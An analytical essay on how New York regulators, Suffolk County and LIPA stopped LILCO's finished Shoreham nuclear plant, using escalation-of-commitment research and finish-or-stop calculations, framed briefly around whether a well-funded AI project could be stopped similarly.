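# The Shoreham nuclear power plant: how a finished megaproject was stopped, and whether a heavily funded AI project could be

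## The plant, its owner and the bodies that could stop it

The Shoreham Nuclear Power Station was a single-reactor plant on the north shore of Long Island, in Suffolk County, about 50 miles east of New York City. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an investor-owned utility serving Suffolk and Nassau counties and part of Queens, announced it in 1965, finished it in the mid-1980s and never sold any power from it. The reactor ran only in tests, at no more than 5 per cent of its rated power. *Termination of Shoreham Nuclear Power Station Operating License* (Taylor, 1995), a staff paper for the federal regulator, put its total operation at the equivalent of about two days at full power.

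On 28 February 1989 LILCO agreed to sell the plant to the State of New York for one dollar and never to run it. On 20 April the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, nonetheless voted 4 to 0 to let LILCO run it at full power, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The New York *Daily News* mocked the licence for coming too late, in a line that *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012) repeats. LILCO's shareholders ratified the sale in June, and by the end of 1994 the state had taken the reactor apart.

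LILCO had reason to want a licence it had promised not to use. A week before the commission's vote, its lawyers, Hunton & Williams (1989), wrote to the NRC that nobody could predict what the shareholders would do, and that the plant would stay shut at least until they met. If the shareholders had voted no, the licence would have left LILCO with a reactor it could lawfully run. Federal permission therefore still mattered in April 1989, but it wasn't enough to get the plant running.

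### Who could permit and who could refuse

The NRC regulated the plant's safety. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, granted the construction permit in 1973. The NRC granted a low-power licence (permission to test at up to 5 per cent of capacity) in 1985 and the full-power licence in 1989. Closing the plant also needed the NRC's consent. When a first deal with the state appeared, the Los Angeles Times (1988) noted that any plan to tear Shoreham down had to go before the commission. Although the NRC could keep a reactor shut, its licence did not oblige LILCO to open one.

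A different regulator, the New York Public Service Commission (PSC), sets what the state's investor-owned utilities may charge. It had no say over whether the reactor was safe, but it could decide who paid for it. In December 1985 it ruled that management's errors had caused $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost and that shareholders must bear that amount, a ruling known as a prudence disallowance. In September 1987 it refused LILCO a rate increase. A spokesman for the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry lobby, told the Los Angeles Times that the plant's fate had been clear from then on.

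Suffolk County had no power to license the plant, but it had leverage because federal rules expected local governments to help plan for an accident. In 1983 the county withdrew its help, arguing that nobody could safely evacuate the area. The NRC changed its rule in 1987 and then licensed Shoreham on an emergency plan that LILCO had written alone. *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, in the Los Angeles Times, therefore oversimplifies in giving the refusal of state and local officials as the reason the plant never opened. The county also sued, and a jury found LILCO and several of its executives guilty of fraud under the federal racketeering statute, according to the television channel News 12. Mike Dawidziak, a political strategist who worked with the plant's opponents, recalled to News 12 that the county legislature began 16 to 2 in favour of the plant and ended 17 to 1 against.

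Governor Mario Cuomo also kept the state out of the evacuation drills, and he negotiated with LILCO on the state's behalf. He had the backing of the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body that the New York State Legislature created in the *Long Island Power Authority Act* (1986). The Act's opening findings state that LILCO's decisions to start Shoreham and to keep building it "were imprudent". LIPA could buy LILCO's shares or assets, or take them by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), as long as customers would not pay higher rates as a result. If it acquired Shoreham, it had to close the plant "forthwith", and the Act barred it from running any nuclear plant. In *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991), the New York Court of Appeals read these powers broadly and upheld the 1989 agreement against three sets of challengers, one of which the United States government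 had joined.

However, LIPA could not close the plant without owning it. To acquire it, LIPA needed either the consent of LILCO's board and shareholders or a contested takeover by the state.

### How a regulated utility earns its money

A utility such as LILCO has captive customers but cannot set its own prices. It builds plants with money from lenders and shareholders, and the interest during construction is added to the cost. When a plant enters service, the regulator decides how much of that cost to accept. Customers then repay that amount through their bills over several decades, along with the plant's running costs and a return on the unpaid balance. In a 1982 brochure, summarised in *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis 2018), LILCO attributed over a third of the project's cost to interest on unfinished work, which it could not yet recover from customers. Once the plant was substantially complete,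 the carrying costs were about $30 million a month, according to the New York Court of Appeals.

Delay was therefore expensive for reasons that had little to do with concrete or labour, and an idle plant was far worse for LILCO than a working one. Patrick Halpin, a former Suffolk County executive, told News 12 that the company wanted to get the plant running so that it could begin recouping the cost. The New York State Legislature found in 1986 that the investment had already raised customers' rates significantly and would probably raise them further if the plant opened. But recovering most of the money depended on a regulator's future decision. The PSC eventually let LILCO collect $4.2 billion for a plant that would never run, as a "regulatory asset", a cost that customers repay over many years.

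### What it cost, and when

The following figures come from the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996), the fullest public record of the estimates. They are not adjusted for inflation.

| Date of estimate | Cost | Size | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $65–75 million | not stated | not stated |
| 1967 | $124 million | 540 MW | spring 1973 |
| 1969 | $217 million | 820 MW | 1975 |
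| 1973 | $560 million | 820 MW | 1977 |
| Final cost | $5.6 billion, of which about $2 billion was the cost of borrowing | 820 MW | major construction complete in 1983 |

Shoreham's final cost was ten times the 1973 estimate, made when LILCO had its permit and had settled on the larger reactor. Newspapers often measured the overrun against 1965 instead, which makes it about 75-fold or more, but that baseline was a preliminary figure for a plant LILCO had not yet designed. The larger reactor explains little of the overrun, because the cost per kilowatt of capacity also rose, from estimates of about $230 in 1967 and $265 in 1969 to a final figure of about $6,800.

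LILCO blamed most of the increase on design changes that federal rules required, and said the county had added to the delay. According to News 12, a 1984 state audit found "gross mismanagement" of the project almost from the start. In its disallowance, the PSC took a position between these two and held management responsible for a quarter of the final cost.

The main dates, chiefly from the New York State Comptroller and Taylor, run as follows.

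| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1965 | LILCO announces the plant |
| 1973 | LILCO receives its permit and begins construction |
| March 1979 | A reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melts down |
| 1983 | Backup diesel generators fail in a test; Suffolk County withdraws from emergency planning |
| February 1985 | The reactor achieves its first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| July 1985 | The NRC grants the low-power licence |
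| December 1985 | The PSC disallows $1.4 billion |
| April 1986 | The Chernobyl reactor explodes in the Soviet Union |
| July 1986 | New York enacts the LIPA law |
| June 1987 | LILCO shuts the reactor down after its last tests |
| 28 February 1989 | LILCO and the state sign the final settlement |
| 21 April 1989 | The NRC issues the full-power licence |
| 28 June 1989 | LILCO's shareholders ratify the settlement |
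| February 1992 | The NRC transfers the licence to LIPA |
| June 1992 | LIPA begins decommissioning |
| August 1994 | LIPA finishes the last physical work |
| 11 April 1995 | The NRC terminates the licence |

Published accounts disagree on several of these points, including the date of the announcement. News 12 gives April 1966, but the Comptroller gives April 1965 and the Court of Appeals also places the plant's conception in 1965, so the earlier year is more likely to be correct.

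The date of Shoreham's completion depends on what counts as complete. The New York State Comptroller dates the end of major construction to 1983 and, elsewhere in the same study, the plant's completion to 1985. The New York Court of Appeals says the plant was "substantially completed" in 1984. These dates are consistent if the heavy building work ended in 1983, the plant as a whole was nearly ready in 1984, and fueling and testing followed in 1985. If a single year is needed, 1984 is a reasonable choice.

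The cost is less certain. In September 1988 the Los Angeles Times, in *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*, gave $5.3 billion. Seven months later the same newspaper gave $5.5 billion, a figure the Court of Appeals also used. The Comptroller's $5.6 billion is LILCO's own claim for building and licensing the plant. Carrying costs of $30 million a month could add a few hundred million dollars within a year, but they can't fully explain the differences, because the court attached its $5.5 billion to 1984. News 12's "at least $6 billion" probably includes some of the cost of closing the plant, because LILCO reported $965 million for decommissioning, closure and property costs, which would bring the total to nearly $6.6 billion. The figure to use for construction is $5.6 billion, though it came from the company.

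The date of the shutdown depends on the purpose of the record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors Undergoing Decommissioning and Permanently Shut Down* lists 28 June 1989, the day of the shareholders' vote, although the reactor had not run for two years. By this record, Shoreham was fully licensed for 68 days before it closed permanently. The same list gives April 1995 as the end of the licence, while the Comptroller gives May. The NRC's order appeared in the Federal Register (1995) on 17 April, so April is correct.

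### Escalation, exit and the points in dispute

Much of the academic interest in Shoreham comes from research on why people and organizations persist with failing projects. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied Shoreham because almost all earlier research was about individuals. Four terms from this field appear below. A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after receiving bad news about it. De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action. Exit occurs when the organization running a project finally abandons it, as LILCO did in 1989.

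Escalation, in this sense, is behaviour that may or may not be foolish. For example, LILCO decided to begin low-power testing in 1985 even though the diesels had failed, the county had withdrawn, and testing would make parts of a clean plant radioactive. Its officials later told the New York State Comptroller that management had thought that a full licence was probable and that further delay would only add to the cost. If management had good reason to expect a licence, the decision may have been reasonable.

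By 1985 the money spent on Shoreham was a sunk cost for Long Island as a whole, because no decision could recover the labour and steel that had gone into the plant. LILCO, however, might still have recovered much of the money, because an operating licence could have led the PSC to let the company collect it from customers. A manager who cited the billions already spent as a reason to continue may have been committing the sunk cost fallacy, or may have been considering what LILCO could still recover.

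In hindsight, Shoreham looked to the Comptroller like a debacle that LILCO could have avoided. LILCO's officials answered that changing rules and uncooperative politicians had left them with no easy decisions. People who agree that the company persisted too long still disagree about whether it was the evacuation dispute, the PSC's control over its revenue, the threat of a takeover or public anger that finally made it stop. They also disagree about whether closing a finished plant was worth what customers went on to pay for it. The case bears on AI only if what stopped Shoreham could also stop an AI project. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may have as much money behind it as LILCO ever did, or more. But LILCO needed a federal licence to run its plant and a state commission's permission to charge customers for it, and it could not move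 the reactor out of Suffolk County.

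## The view that LILCO was trapped by escalating commitment

LILCO had many chances to stop, but it carried on through the cost increases of the early 1970s, the accident at Three Mile Island, the county's withdrawal in 1983, the PSC's disallowance and Chernobyl. A single misjudgement can't easily explain this, because the managers of 1985 knew much that those of 1973 could not have known.

Ross and Staw examined LILCO's decision to build and operate the plant over 23 years, starting in 1966. They reported support for a "temporal model" of escalation, in which several forces tie an organization to a project and their relative weight shifts over time. For example, a company might start a plant because it expects a profit, then continue because of public commitments or its own routines after the expected profit has shrunk.

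This account is attractive because it doesn't assume that anyone at LILCO was foolish in 1965, or foolish in the same way for two decades. It also offers an explanation for why a company full of engineers and accountants continued after the figures had turned so bad. If Ross and Staw are right, the figures were by then only one of the reasons LILCO stayed with Shoreham, and perhaps not the most important.

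### From the laboratory to the organization

The theory began with individuals. *The critical point*, a paper on the psychology of ending projects, briefly describes an experiment on personal responsibility that Staw published in 1976, in which a decision-maker who had chosen between alternatives could later decide again. At the time, Staw attributed escalation to self-justification. He argued that people responsible for a choice that has gone badly put more into it because success would show they had been right.

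*Escalation of commitment behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a doctoral thesis that reviews the whole field, traces how Staw then widened the idea. In 1979 Fox and Staw distinguished the need to justify a decision to oneself from the need to justify it to others. They studied administrators with insecure jobs whose policies met resistance. They argued that clear evidence of failure weakens both needs, while ambiguous evidence strengthens them.

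In 1981 Staw added another factor in escalation, the perceived cause of a setback. Managers have much more reason to invest again if they blame something outside the project that will probably pass than if they blame something central to the project. Staw warned that people with a decision to justify tend to find outside causes and overlook internal ones. But he did not think escalation was inevitable, and noted that some people with heavy responsibility gradually reduced their commitment as they learned more.

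By the mid-1980s, researchers had suggested many causes of escalating commitment. In their 1986 study of Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, Ross and Staw sorted these into project, psychological, social and structural forces. They soon renamed the last group "organizational", and their 1989 article in *Science* kept the same four groups. Staw told Rice in 2005 that he had started with a purely cognitive explanation and later realized that "many psychological and social processes" could produce the same behaviour.

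### Four forces and the decisions that fit them

For each of the four forces, the public record contains at least one LILCO decision that fits. But LILCO may have had ordinary business reasons for these decisions, so the fit shows only that the theory could explain them.

Staw and Ross defined project forces as the "objective features of the project", such as its timing. A large building project consumes money for years before it earns any, so early losses cause little alarm, whereas a manager would soon notice trouble in a venture that should pay back quickly. LILCO's decision to begin construction in 1973 fits this pattern. The cost estimate had risen sharply, but LILCO did not expect to finish the plant until 1977, and any large power station would have had costs and no revenue at that stage.

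The cost of stopping is another feature of a project that can push a company to continue. Even a poor project may be cheaper to continue than to end if the company can recover little by selling what it has built and must also pay to close it. LILCO raised its closing costs in 1985, when its low-power tests contaminated the plant.

Staw and Ross used a comparison, which Rice repeats, to show why some spending looks like progress. A person waiting for a bus is closer to catching it with every minute that passes, so the waiting is an investment. A caller on hold gets no closer to an answer by waiting if the system doesn't take calls in order. Until about 1984, LILCO was like the person waiting for the bus, because each month of construction brought a finished plant nearer. After that it was more like the caller, because spending more on the plant did little to win over the county, the governor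 or the PSC.

Psychological forces distort a manager's judgement of the project or bind the manager to an earlier choice. People tend to discount bad reports about something they have chosen. They also infer from their own past investments that they must believe in the project. They dislike waste, and they may treat the amount of money spent as a measure of how close the project is to completion. Some managers have also learned what Staw called a "turnaround script", a general belief that failing situations eventually recover. A history of alternating success and failure makes all this worse, because managers always have some recent good news to hold on to.

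LILCO's news from 1985 onwards was mixed in this way. The low-power licence and the disallowance came within six months of each other, and the NRC made its helpful rule change in the same year that the PSC refused a rate increase. The decision to start testing in 1985 therefore fits the psychological forces as well as the project forces. The turnaround script could explain why management believed a full licence was probable. The company also blamed its overruns on regulators and the county, the kind of outside causes Staw had warned about.

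Neither point is strong evidence of bias, however. Management correctly predicted that the NRC would grant the full licence, which it did in 1989, but wrongly assumed that a licence would be enough. The PSC attributed only a quarter of the final cost to management's errors, so the outside causes LILCO cited could explain much of the rest.

Social forces come from the manager's relations with other people. Someone who stops a project admits a mistake in public. Staw described a "norm for consistency", under which people rate a leader who persists above one who experiments and changes course, and give the highest ratings to one who persists through trouble and then succeeds. Subordinates also tend to soften bad news before passing it up. *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, Sleesman's summary of later research, also reports that managers often reinforce a failing strategy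 because they are afraid to disagree openly with the chief executive, whom outside analysts praise as bold and decisive.

After Suffolk County withdrew in 1983, LILCO wrote an emergency plan on its own. Dropping the plant then would have meant conceding the argument over evacuation to a public opponent. Fox and Staw's administrators, whose policies were contested, were in a similar position. But LILCO also needed an emergency plan to get its licence, so a company under no social pressure might have done the same.

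Organizational forces can keep a project alive even when few individuals would choose to continue it. Jobs, budgets and long-range plans come to depend on it. According to Rice, Ross and Staw observed in their Shoreham study that an organization with several projects may keep an escalation going indefinitely by setting the losses on one against its overall earnings.

LILCO had this kind of support. Its customers kept buying electricity that did not come from Shoreham, and that income let it hold on to an idle plant from June 1987 until February 1989, which a company with no other income could hardly have done. Staw also described a related trap, in which an individual can claim the benefits of a decision while a larger body absorbs the costs. A utility that hopes to charge its customers for a plant faces something like this temptation, although the 1985 disallowance showed LILCO that it could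 not count on charging them for all of it.

### What Shoreham added to the study of Expo 86

The Expo study had proposed three phases, and in 1987 Staw and Ross expanded these to four. For each phase they marked every force with a plus, a minus or a zero, according to its effect on the desire to continue. They were therefore claiming when each force acts, as well as listing the forces. They revised the phases for the *Science* article and again for Shoreham.

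A world's fair opens on a set date and closes some months later, so the project ends even if its organizer keeps spending. Expo 86 opened in the same year that Ross and Staw published their study of it. The fair was useful for studying how commitment builds up, but it offered little evidence of how an organization gives up. Shoreham had no set date, so LILCO could postpone the plant's opening year after year, and the project ended only when the company agreed to abandon it. Shoreham was therefore a much better case for studying exit, and Ross and Staw say it helped them develop new theory on how escalation episodes are finally resolved.

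They reported support for the model, but Rice says of the same study that Shoreham did not entirely fit the model. He adds that the study raised doubts about whether any model could predict the order in which the forces apply.

These two accounts are compatible if all the forces appeared at Shoreham and their weight changed, but in a different sequence from the one Ross and Staw had expected. That is still a large concession, because the model's predictions came from the order of its phases. Without that order, the model is a list of forces that may act at any time, and a long enough list will match almost any history. Staw himself seems to have moved away from phases. In 1997 he published an entirely new model, which *Project selection and termination* describes as representing the aggregate effect of the forces.

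Shoreham also led Ross and Staw to add a fifth group, contextual effects, for forces outside the organization. The case would be hard to describe without it, because outside bodies pushed LILCO in both directions. The NRC's rule change and its vote for a full-power licence gave the company grounds for hope, while the county, the PSC and the law that created LIPA worked against it.

The addition also bears on exit. If an organization can cover one project's losses indefinitely from its other earnings, even very bad news about the project may never be enough to stop it. Someone would then have to cut off those earnings or offer terms on which the organization could leave. LILCO's exit fits this reasoning because it was a negotiated agreement with New York State, but a company whose prospects had worsened could also have reached such an agreement through sober calculation. Judging how much each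 outside pressure contributed requires the history of the settlement.

### How well the forces stand up elsewhere

Other research can show whether the proposed forces are real, even if it can't show that they operated at LILCO. The broadest attempt is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It covers the many causes that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years and compares the power of the theories behind them. This compares the theories more fairly than a case study can, since someone who studies a single history can usually make every theory fit. But a cause with a strong average effect may have had little effect at a particular company.

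Researchers disagree even about the sunk cost effect, the best-known psychological cause of escalating commitment. Wang combined 20 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* and found a large effect. But Garland and Conlon (1998) found no typical sunk cost effect in studies of experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. These participants cared instead about how close the project was to completion. Garland and Conlon suggest that finishing gradually becomes a goal in its own right and displaces the goals the project was meant to serve.

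Money spent and work completed normally rise together. In 1984 LILCO had both a huge sunk cost and a nearly finished plant, so its behaviour that year does not show whether it was trying to recover its money or to finish the plant. Neither motive explains its decision to begin construction in 1973, when it had spent relatively little and built almost nothing. After 1985 there was little left to build, yet the company held on for more than three years. A wish to finish could explain this only if LILCO's managers regarded the plant as unfinished until it was selling power, which is possible. A wish to recover the money explains it more directly, whether or not acting on that wish was a fallacy.

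Staw later moved from studying single projects to studying larger numbers of real decisions. In 1995 he and Hoang tested whether how much professional basketball teams had paid for players affected how the teams used them afterwards. In 1997 he and other colleagues studied bad loans at banks and found, in Rice's summary, that a bank stopped extending a loan when the manager who had approved it left. The bank study is good evidence that self-justification occurs in organizations as well as in laboratories.

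If personal responsibility had been the main reason for LILCO's commitment to Shoreham, that commitment should have weakened as the people who chose the plant left. But it outlasted most of them, since few of the executives of 1965 can still have been in charge in 1989. There was some continuity, however. Matthew Cordaro, who became LILCO's senior vice president of operations, had served on the team that selected the site, according to News 12's *Power of the People*. On balance, the length of the project supports Ross and Staw's organizational explanation over a purely personal one.

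Recent research on organizations gives that explanation some support. Sleesman and three colleagues reviewed studies of escalation in a range of real settings, and he singles out optimism as a factor that appeared consistently. One of the studies looked at an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade despite patients' complaints, rising mortality and outside investigations. Its staff focused on positive feedback and dismissed evidence of failure. LILCO also carried on despite outside criticism, but the hospital ignored patients and investigators who had no obvious reason to mislead it, whereas many of LILCO's critics were its opponents in court and in politics. A company may discount what its opponents say and still be realistic.

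Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Project Escalation*, come closer to the temporal model. They compared 15 published cases of large information systems projects in escalation situations. The projects persisted, they argue, because decision-makers could draw on a variety of socially accepted justifications, and used different ones at different stages. The justifications for Shoreham changed in a similar way. When LILCO announced the plant, nuclear power "was the future", as Patrick Halpin told News 12. By 1985, when that argument would have persuaded few people on Long Island, management argued that a licence was probable and that delay would only add to the cost. The study supports the general claim that the reasons for persistence change, but not the model's fixed sequence of forces, which Shoreham did not follow.

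### One case, chosen because it failed

Researchers who study escalation look for projects that went badly wrong, and Shoreham was an obvious choice. But managers of successful projects also dislike waste, defend their decisions in public and hear softened versions of bad news. If their plants open and earn money, people call them determined. More detail about LILCO therefore can't show whether these pressures cause disasters. To learn that, researchers would have to compare Shoreham with projects that faced the same pressures and succeeded, and with others whose owners stopped early. The 15 projects that Berente and colleagues compared don't allow this, because all of them were escalation cases too.

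Ross and Staw have a partial reply. They presented their study as a way "to provide additional grounding for an organizational theory", in a field that had few organizational cases of any kind. A well-chosen failure is a reasonable place to look for forces that a laboratory would miss, such as the contextual effects they found. But they also claimed that the case supported their model, and a single case selected for its outcome is poor support for a causal claim. It is better evidence against the order the model predicts, because even one exception counts against such a prediction.

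Another difficulty is that "escalation" has had more than one meaning. In 1987 Staw and Ross defined an escalation situation as one in which the consequences of both persisting and withdrawing are uncertain. LILCO was in such a situation for most of the project's life. Two years later they called escalation "a decision pathology" and described it as persistence in a failing course of action. Applying that description to LILCO requires showing that the project was already failing when the company decided to continue, and that management could have known it. Rice considers escalation research generally poor, partly because researchers have not adequately defined terms such as success, failure and commitment.

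Managers can also persist with a project past the point of profit without making any error. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a computer model of how managers recommit resources to a project, and it produced the pattern that researchers call escalation even though the simulated managers made no decision errors. For example, a company might begin a plant that will be worth $2 billion, expecting to pay $1 billion. After spending the money, it learns that it needs another $1 billion, and this happens twice more. Each time, it makes sense to pay $1 billion for something worth $2 billion, yet the company ends up spending $4 billion. If its managers could not have foreseen the overruns, they did nothing wrong. After two or three such surprises, however, they ought to distrust the next estimate, and failing to do so would be an error of the kind Staw described.

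LILCO's persistence alone therefore does not establish that it was trapped. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) suggests looking at how a decision-maker perceives, at each stage, the costs and benefits of completing a project and those of stopping it. For Shoreham, this would mean using records from 1973, 1983 and 1985 to find out what LILCO's managers expected to spend and earn at each of those times. The explanation that LILCO officials gave the New York State Comptroller came after the event, and the company had a reputation to defend. The theory of self-justification gives readers good reason to be suspicious of that explanation, but it does not establish what management believed in 1985.

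## The view that finishing the plant made economic sense

A few months before LILCO began testing the reactor, Madsen (1984), the company's vice president of corporate planning, swore to the NRC in *Affidavit of Adam M. Madsen* that Long Island needed the plant at once. He was answering a state forecast that put the need 13 years away. The affidavit is advocacy, because LILCO was seeking a licence, but it records some of management's reasoning before anyone knew the outcome, and its figures can be compared with what happened later.

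### Rising demand and imported oil

Growing demand for electricity gave LILCO an ordinary reason to want a large new power station in the 1960s. American demand grew by a steady 7 per cent a year through the 1950s and 1960s, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. At that rate consumption doubles in about ten years. Big plants took years to plan and build, so utilities had to order them before the demand existed. LILCO's officials told the New York State Comptroller that they enlarged the reactor to 820 MW in 1969 because of growth and economies of scale.

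Nuclear power was also a conventional choice. According to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration, it appeared to be the cheapest new source of round-the-clock electricity between 1967 and 1977. The New American, an advocacy magazine and not a strong source, adds that the Atomic Energy Commission was encouraging utilities to build reactors. This encouragement helps explain why LILCO began the plant, but it did not oblige the company to finish it.

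By the time LILCO's cost estimate for Shoreham reached $1.5 billion, national growth in electricity demand had fallen to around 3 per cent a year, Time reported. Other utilities responded by cancelling plants. According to the Energy Information Administration, they had abandoned 100 reactors by the end of 1982, 72 of them since 1977, and cited lower demand forecasts in about half the cases.

These cancellations weaken one defence of LILCO. Marburger (1983), in *Draft Introduction to Shoreham Report*, wrote that no one had anticipated the oil crises or the halt in regional growth. Marburger chaired Governor Cuomo's fact-finding panel, and he admitted that the draft reflected his own point of view. He was probably right about the 1960s, but by the late 1970s the slowdown had already happened.

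LILCO lowered its own forecast too, but its 1983 study *Shoreham operation versus Shoreham abandonment*, which Madsen directed, still predicted a shortage of generating capacity from 1985. In his 1984 affidavit, Madsen put the shortfall without Shoreham at 202 MW in 1985, rising to 397 MW in 1989, and warned of 6 to 12 brownouts a year. He conceded that New York State as a whole might not need the plant until the mid-1990s. But he argued that Long Island had few transmission links to the rest of the state and could not get a new one before 1991.

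In the short run, the evidence favored Madsen. The State Energy Office had forecast 1984 sales on Long Island of 12,909 gigawatt-hours. With two weeks of the year left, Madsen reported 13,574, about 5 per cent more. The state's forecasters had expected sales to decline for years, but sales were rising. Even so, his figures imply growth of only about 3 per cent over 1983, less than half the national rate of the 1960s.

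The longer-range forecast seems to have been less accurate. In the early 1990s, when LIPA considered converting Shoreham to a gas-fired plant, LILCO objected that the island would not need more capacity until at least 2005, and the State Energy Office now agreed. Shoreham had supplied no power in the meantime. Other sources may have covered some of the shortfall, since Madsen had expected LILCO's share of another reactor, Nine Mile Point 2, to remove about half of it for 1988 and 1989.

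Supply eventually became tight. Long Island's demand reached a record 4,906 MW in 2001, according to EC&M's *LIPA Announces Electric Demand Forecast for Summer 2002*. The next year, LIPA was looking for more power on the island after its two main cables failed within two weeks. Madsen had been right to worry about the cables, but this was 17 years after the date he had predicted for a shortage.

His forecast was also partly circular. He accused the state of assuming excessive rate increases, totalling about 82 per cent over four years, which would discourage people from using electricity. LILCO planned no increase in 1985 and at most 9 per cent a year after that. Yet LILCO also hoped to charge its customers for a plant costing billions of dollars, which Marburger expected would give them the highest electricity rates in the country. The more customers paid for Shoreham, the less electricity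 they would buy, which would reduce the need for the plant.

LILCO had a stronger case for Shoreham as a replacement for oil than as a way to meet growing demand, because a reactor can replace oil even if demand never grows. Long Island's power stations ran almost entirely on foreign oil, and Madsen estimated that each month without Shoreham meant burning another $20 million worth. The Energy Information Administration accepted this reasoning for the industry as a whole, concluding that many of the reactors utilities had cancelled or might cancel would bring net benefits if completed, mainly by replacing oil and gas.

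### The finish-or-stop calculation

Whether to finish a partly built plant depends on the future costs and benefits. The simplest rule is to finish if the chance of getting a licence, multiplied by the value of a working plant, is greater than the remaining cost.

Suppose a working plant is worth $3 billion and finishing it will cost another $0.6 billion. Finishing is worthwhile if the chance of a licence is above 0.6 divided by 3, or 20 per cent. The calculation leaves out money already spent, so the threshold is the same whether the owner has spent $1 billion or $5 billion.

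A value of $3 billion is reasonable for Shoreham on LILCO's own figures. Oil savings of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, are worth about that much over 30 years when discounted at 7 per cent a year. This estimate is generous because it leaves out the cost of running the reactor and assumes that oil would stay as expensive as it was in 1984, whereas the price collapsed in 1986. If the savings were half as large, the chance needed would double to 40 per cent.

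The remaining cost is harder to estimate. In August 1983, Marburger described Shoreham as "essentially complete" and as a $3.4 billion facility, but LILCO's final figure was $2.2 billion higher. Some of the difference was interest on money LILCO had already borrowed, which was not a cost of finishing because the company owed it either way. If half of the difference was spending that LILCO could have avoided by stopping, the remaining cost in 1983 was $1.1 billion, and finishing made economic sense only if the chance of a licence was at least 37 per cent.

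The rule also applies to LILCO's decision to test the reactor in 1985. Decommissioning the plant eventually cost $181.5 million and disposing of the contaminated fuel $115 million, according to the Comptroller. If testing added all of this, about $0.3 billion, to the cost of closing, and LILCO could not get a full licence without testing, then testing was justified if the chance of getting the licence was above about 10 per cent. This leaves aside other remaining costs. If a licence was as likely as management believed, testing was clearly justified.

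### Why past spending mattered to LILCO

The calculation so far is for Long Island as a whole. LILCO, however, hoped to recover its past spending from customers. Suppose that the PSC would let the company recover all of its spending if the plant entered service and none of it otherwise. LILCO should then finish if

chance of a licence > remaining cost ÷ (past spending + remaining cost).

If finishing a plant takes another $0.6 billion, a company that has already spent $1 billion needs a 37.5 per cent chance of recovering its total costs to make finishing worthwhile. A company that has spent $3 billion needs only a 17 per cent chance, and one that has spent $5 billion needs 11 per cent. Past spending therefore makes continuing more attractive, and this reasoning does not commit the sunk cost fallacy. But LILCO's gain would come from its customers, so a decision that made sense for the company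 could still leave Long Island worse off.

The assumption that LILCO would recover nothing from an abandoned plant was too pessimistic. The Energy Information Administration examined how regulators had treated 33 cancelled reactors at 21 sites, each site with losses of more than $50 million. Most often, regulators placed most of the cost on customers and taxpayers rather than on investors. They first decided which costs the company had incurred prudently, and only those could be recovered. Some regulators then allowed the company to recover all of these costs, some allowed part, and some allowed none.

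New York decided such questions case by case. Madsen's list of his past testimony included a PSC proceeding on LILCO's loss after a state siting board rejected its New Haven nuclear project. His most recent testimony was in an inquiry into whether LILCO had acted prudently on another planned plant, at Jamesport. LILCO therefore had grounds to expect some compensation if it gave up Shoreham, but no guarantee.

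The earlier cases were also little guide to what the PSC would do with a loss this large. American utilities had spent about $10 billion in total on the 100 reactors they had cancelled by 1982, and Shoreham alone had cost a third of that. Marburger wrote that there was "no precedent" for abandoning a $3.4 billion facility that produced something useful.

The terms of any compensation mattered as much as the amount. This illustration assumes that LILCO has spent $3 billion, still has to spend $0.6 billion, and will recover all of its spending if the plant runs.

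| What the PSC allows if the plant never runs | Chance of a licence needed to justify finishing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| Half of all spending, whenever LILCO stops | 17% |
| Half of the first $3 billion, but none of the last $0.6 billion | 29% |
| Half of the $3 billion if LILCO stops now, but nothing if it finishes and fails | 58% |

A promise to refund half of all spending gives the company no more reason to stop, because it also refunds half of the last $0.6 billion. A regulator can make stopping early attractive only by treating the company better if it stops now than if it carries on and fails. LILCO had no such promise. As long as it believed that a licence was more likely than not, even the last arrangement in the table would barely have affected its decision.

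LILCO did compare finishing the plant with stopping, in a 1983 study. The Hudson Institute, a research organization, prepared another study for the company on what would happen if Shoreham failed to open. Union Associates' *The Hudson Institute Report on Shoreham* (1983), written for Suffolk County, argued that the institute had made serious errors and relied without justification on LILCO's data and assumptions. LILCO may therefore have made the right comparison but used figures that favoured the answer it wanted.

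### Persistence without a decision error

*The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) bases its computer model of escalation without decision errors on Expo 86, not Shoreham.

At the start, the simulated manager expects the project to cost $500,000 and bring in $750,000 in benefits over 48 months. Each unit of work actually costs more than it brings in, so the results are poor from the first month. The manager updates these expectations by averaging the original estimates with a projection of recent results, gradually giving the original estimates less weight. In month 17 the expected cost overtakes the expected benefit, but the manager continues to the end because stopping still looks more expensive than finishing.

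The cost of stopping in the model is the money spent so far, plus any penalties for closing, minus the benefits received so far. Bowen and Radzicki's later version also includes sunk costs in the cost of stopping. Past spending is part of the cost of finishing too, so the two amounts should cancel out, and including them need not be the sunk cost fallacy. But they cancel only once the manager's forecast has caught up with the project's actual cost. Until then, an overrun counts fully against stopping and only partly against finishing. Halfway through the project, the original estimates still make up about a third of the forecast.

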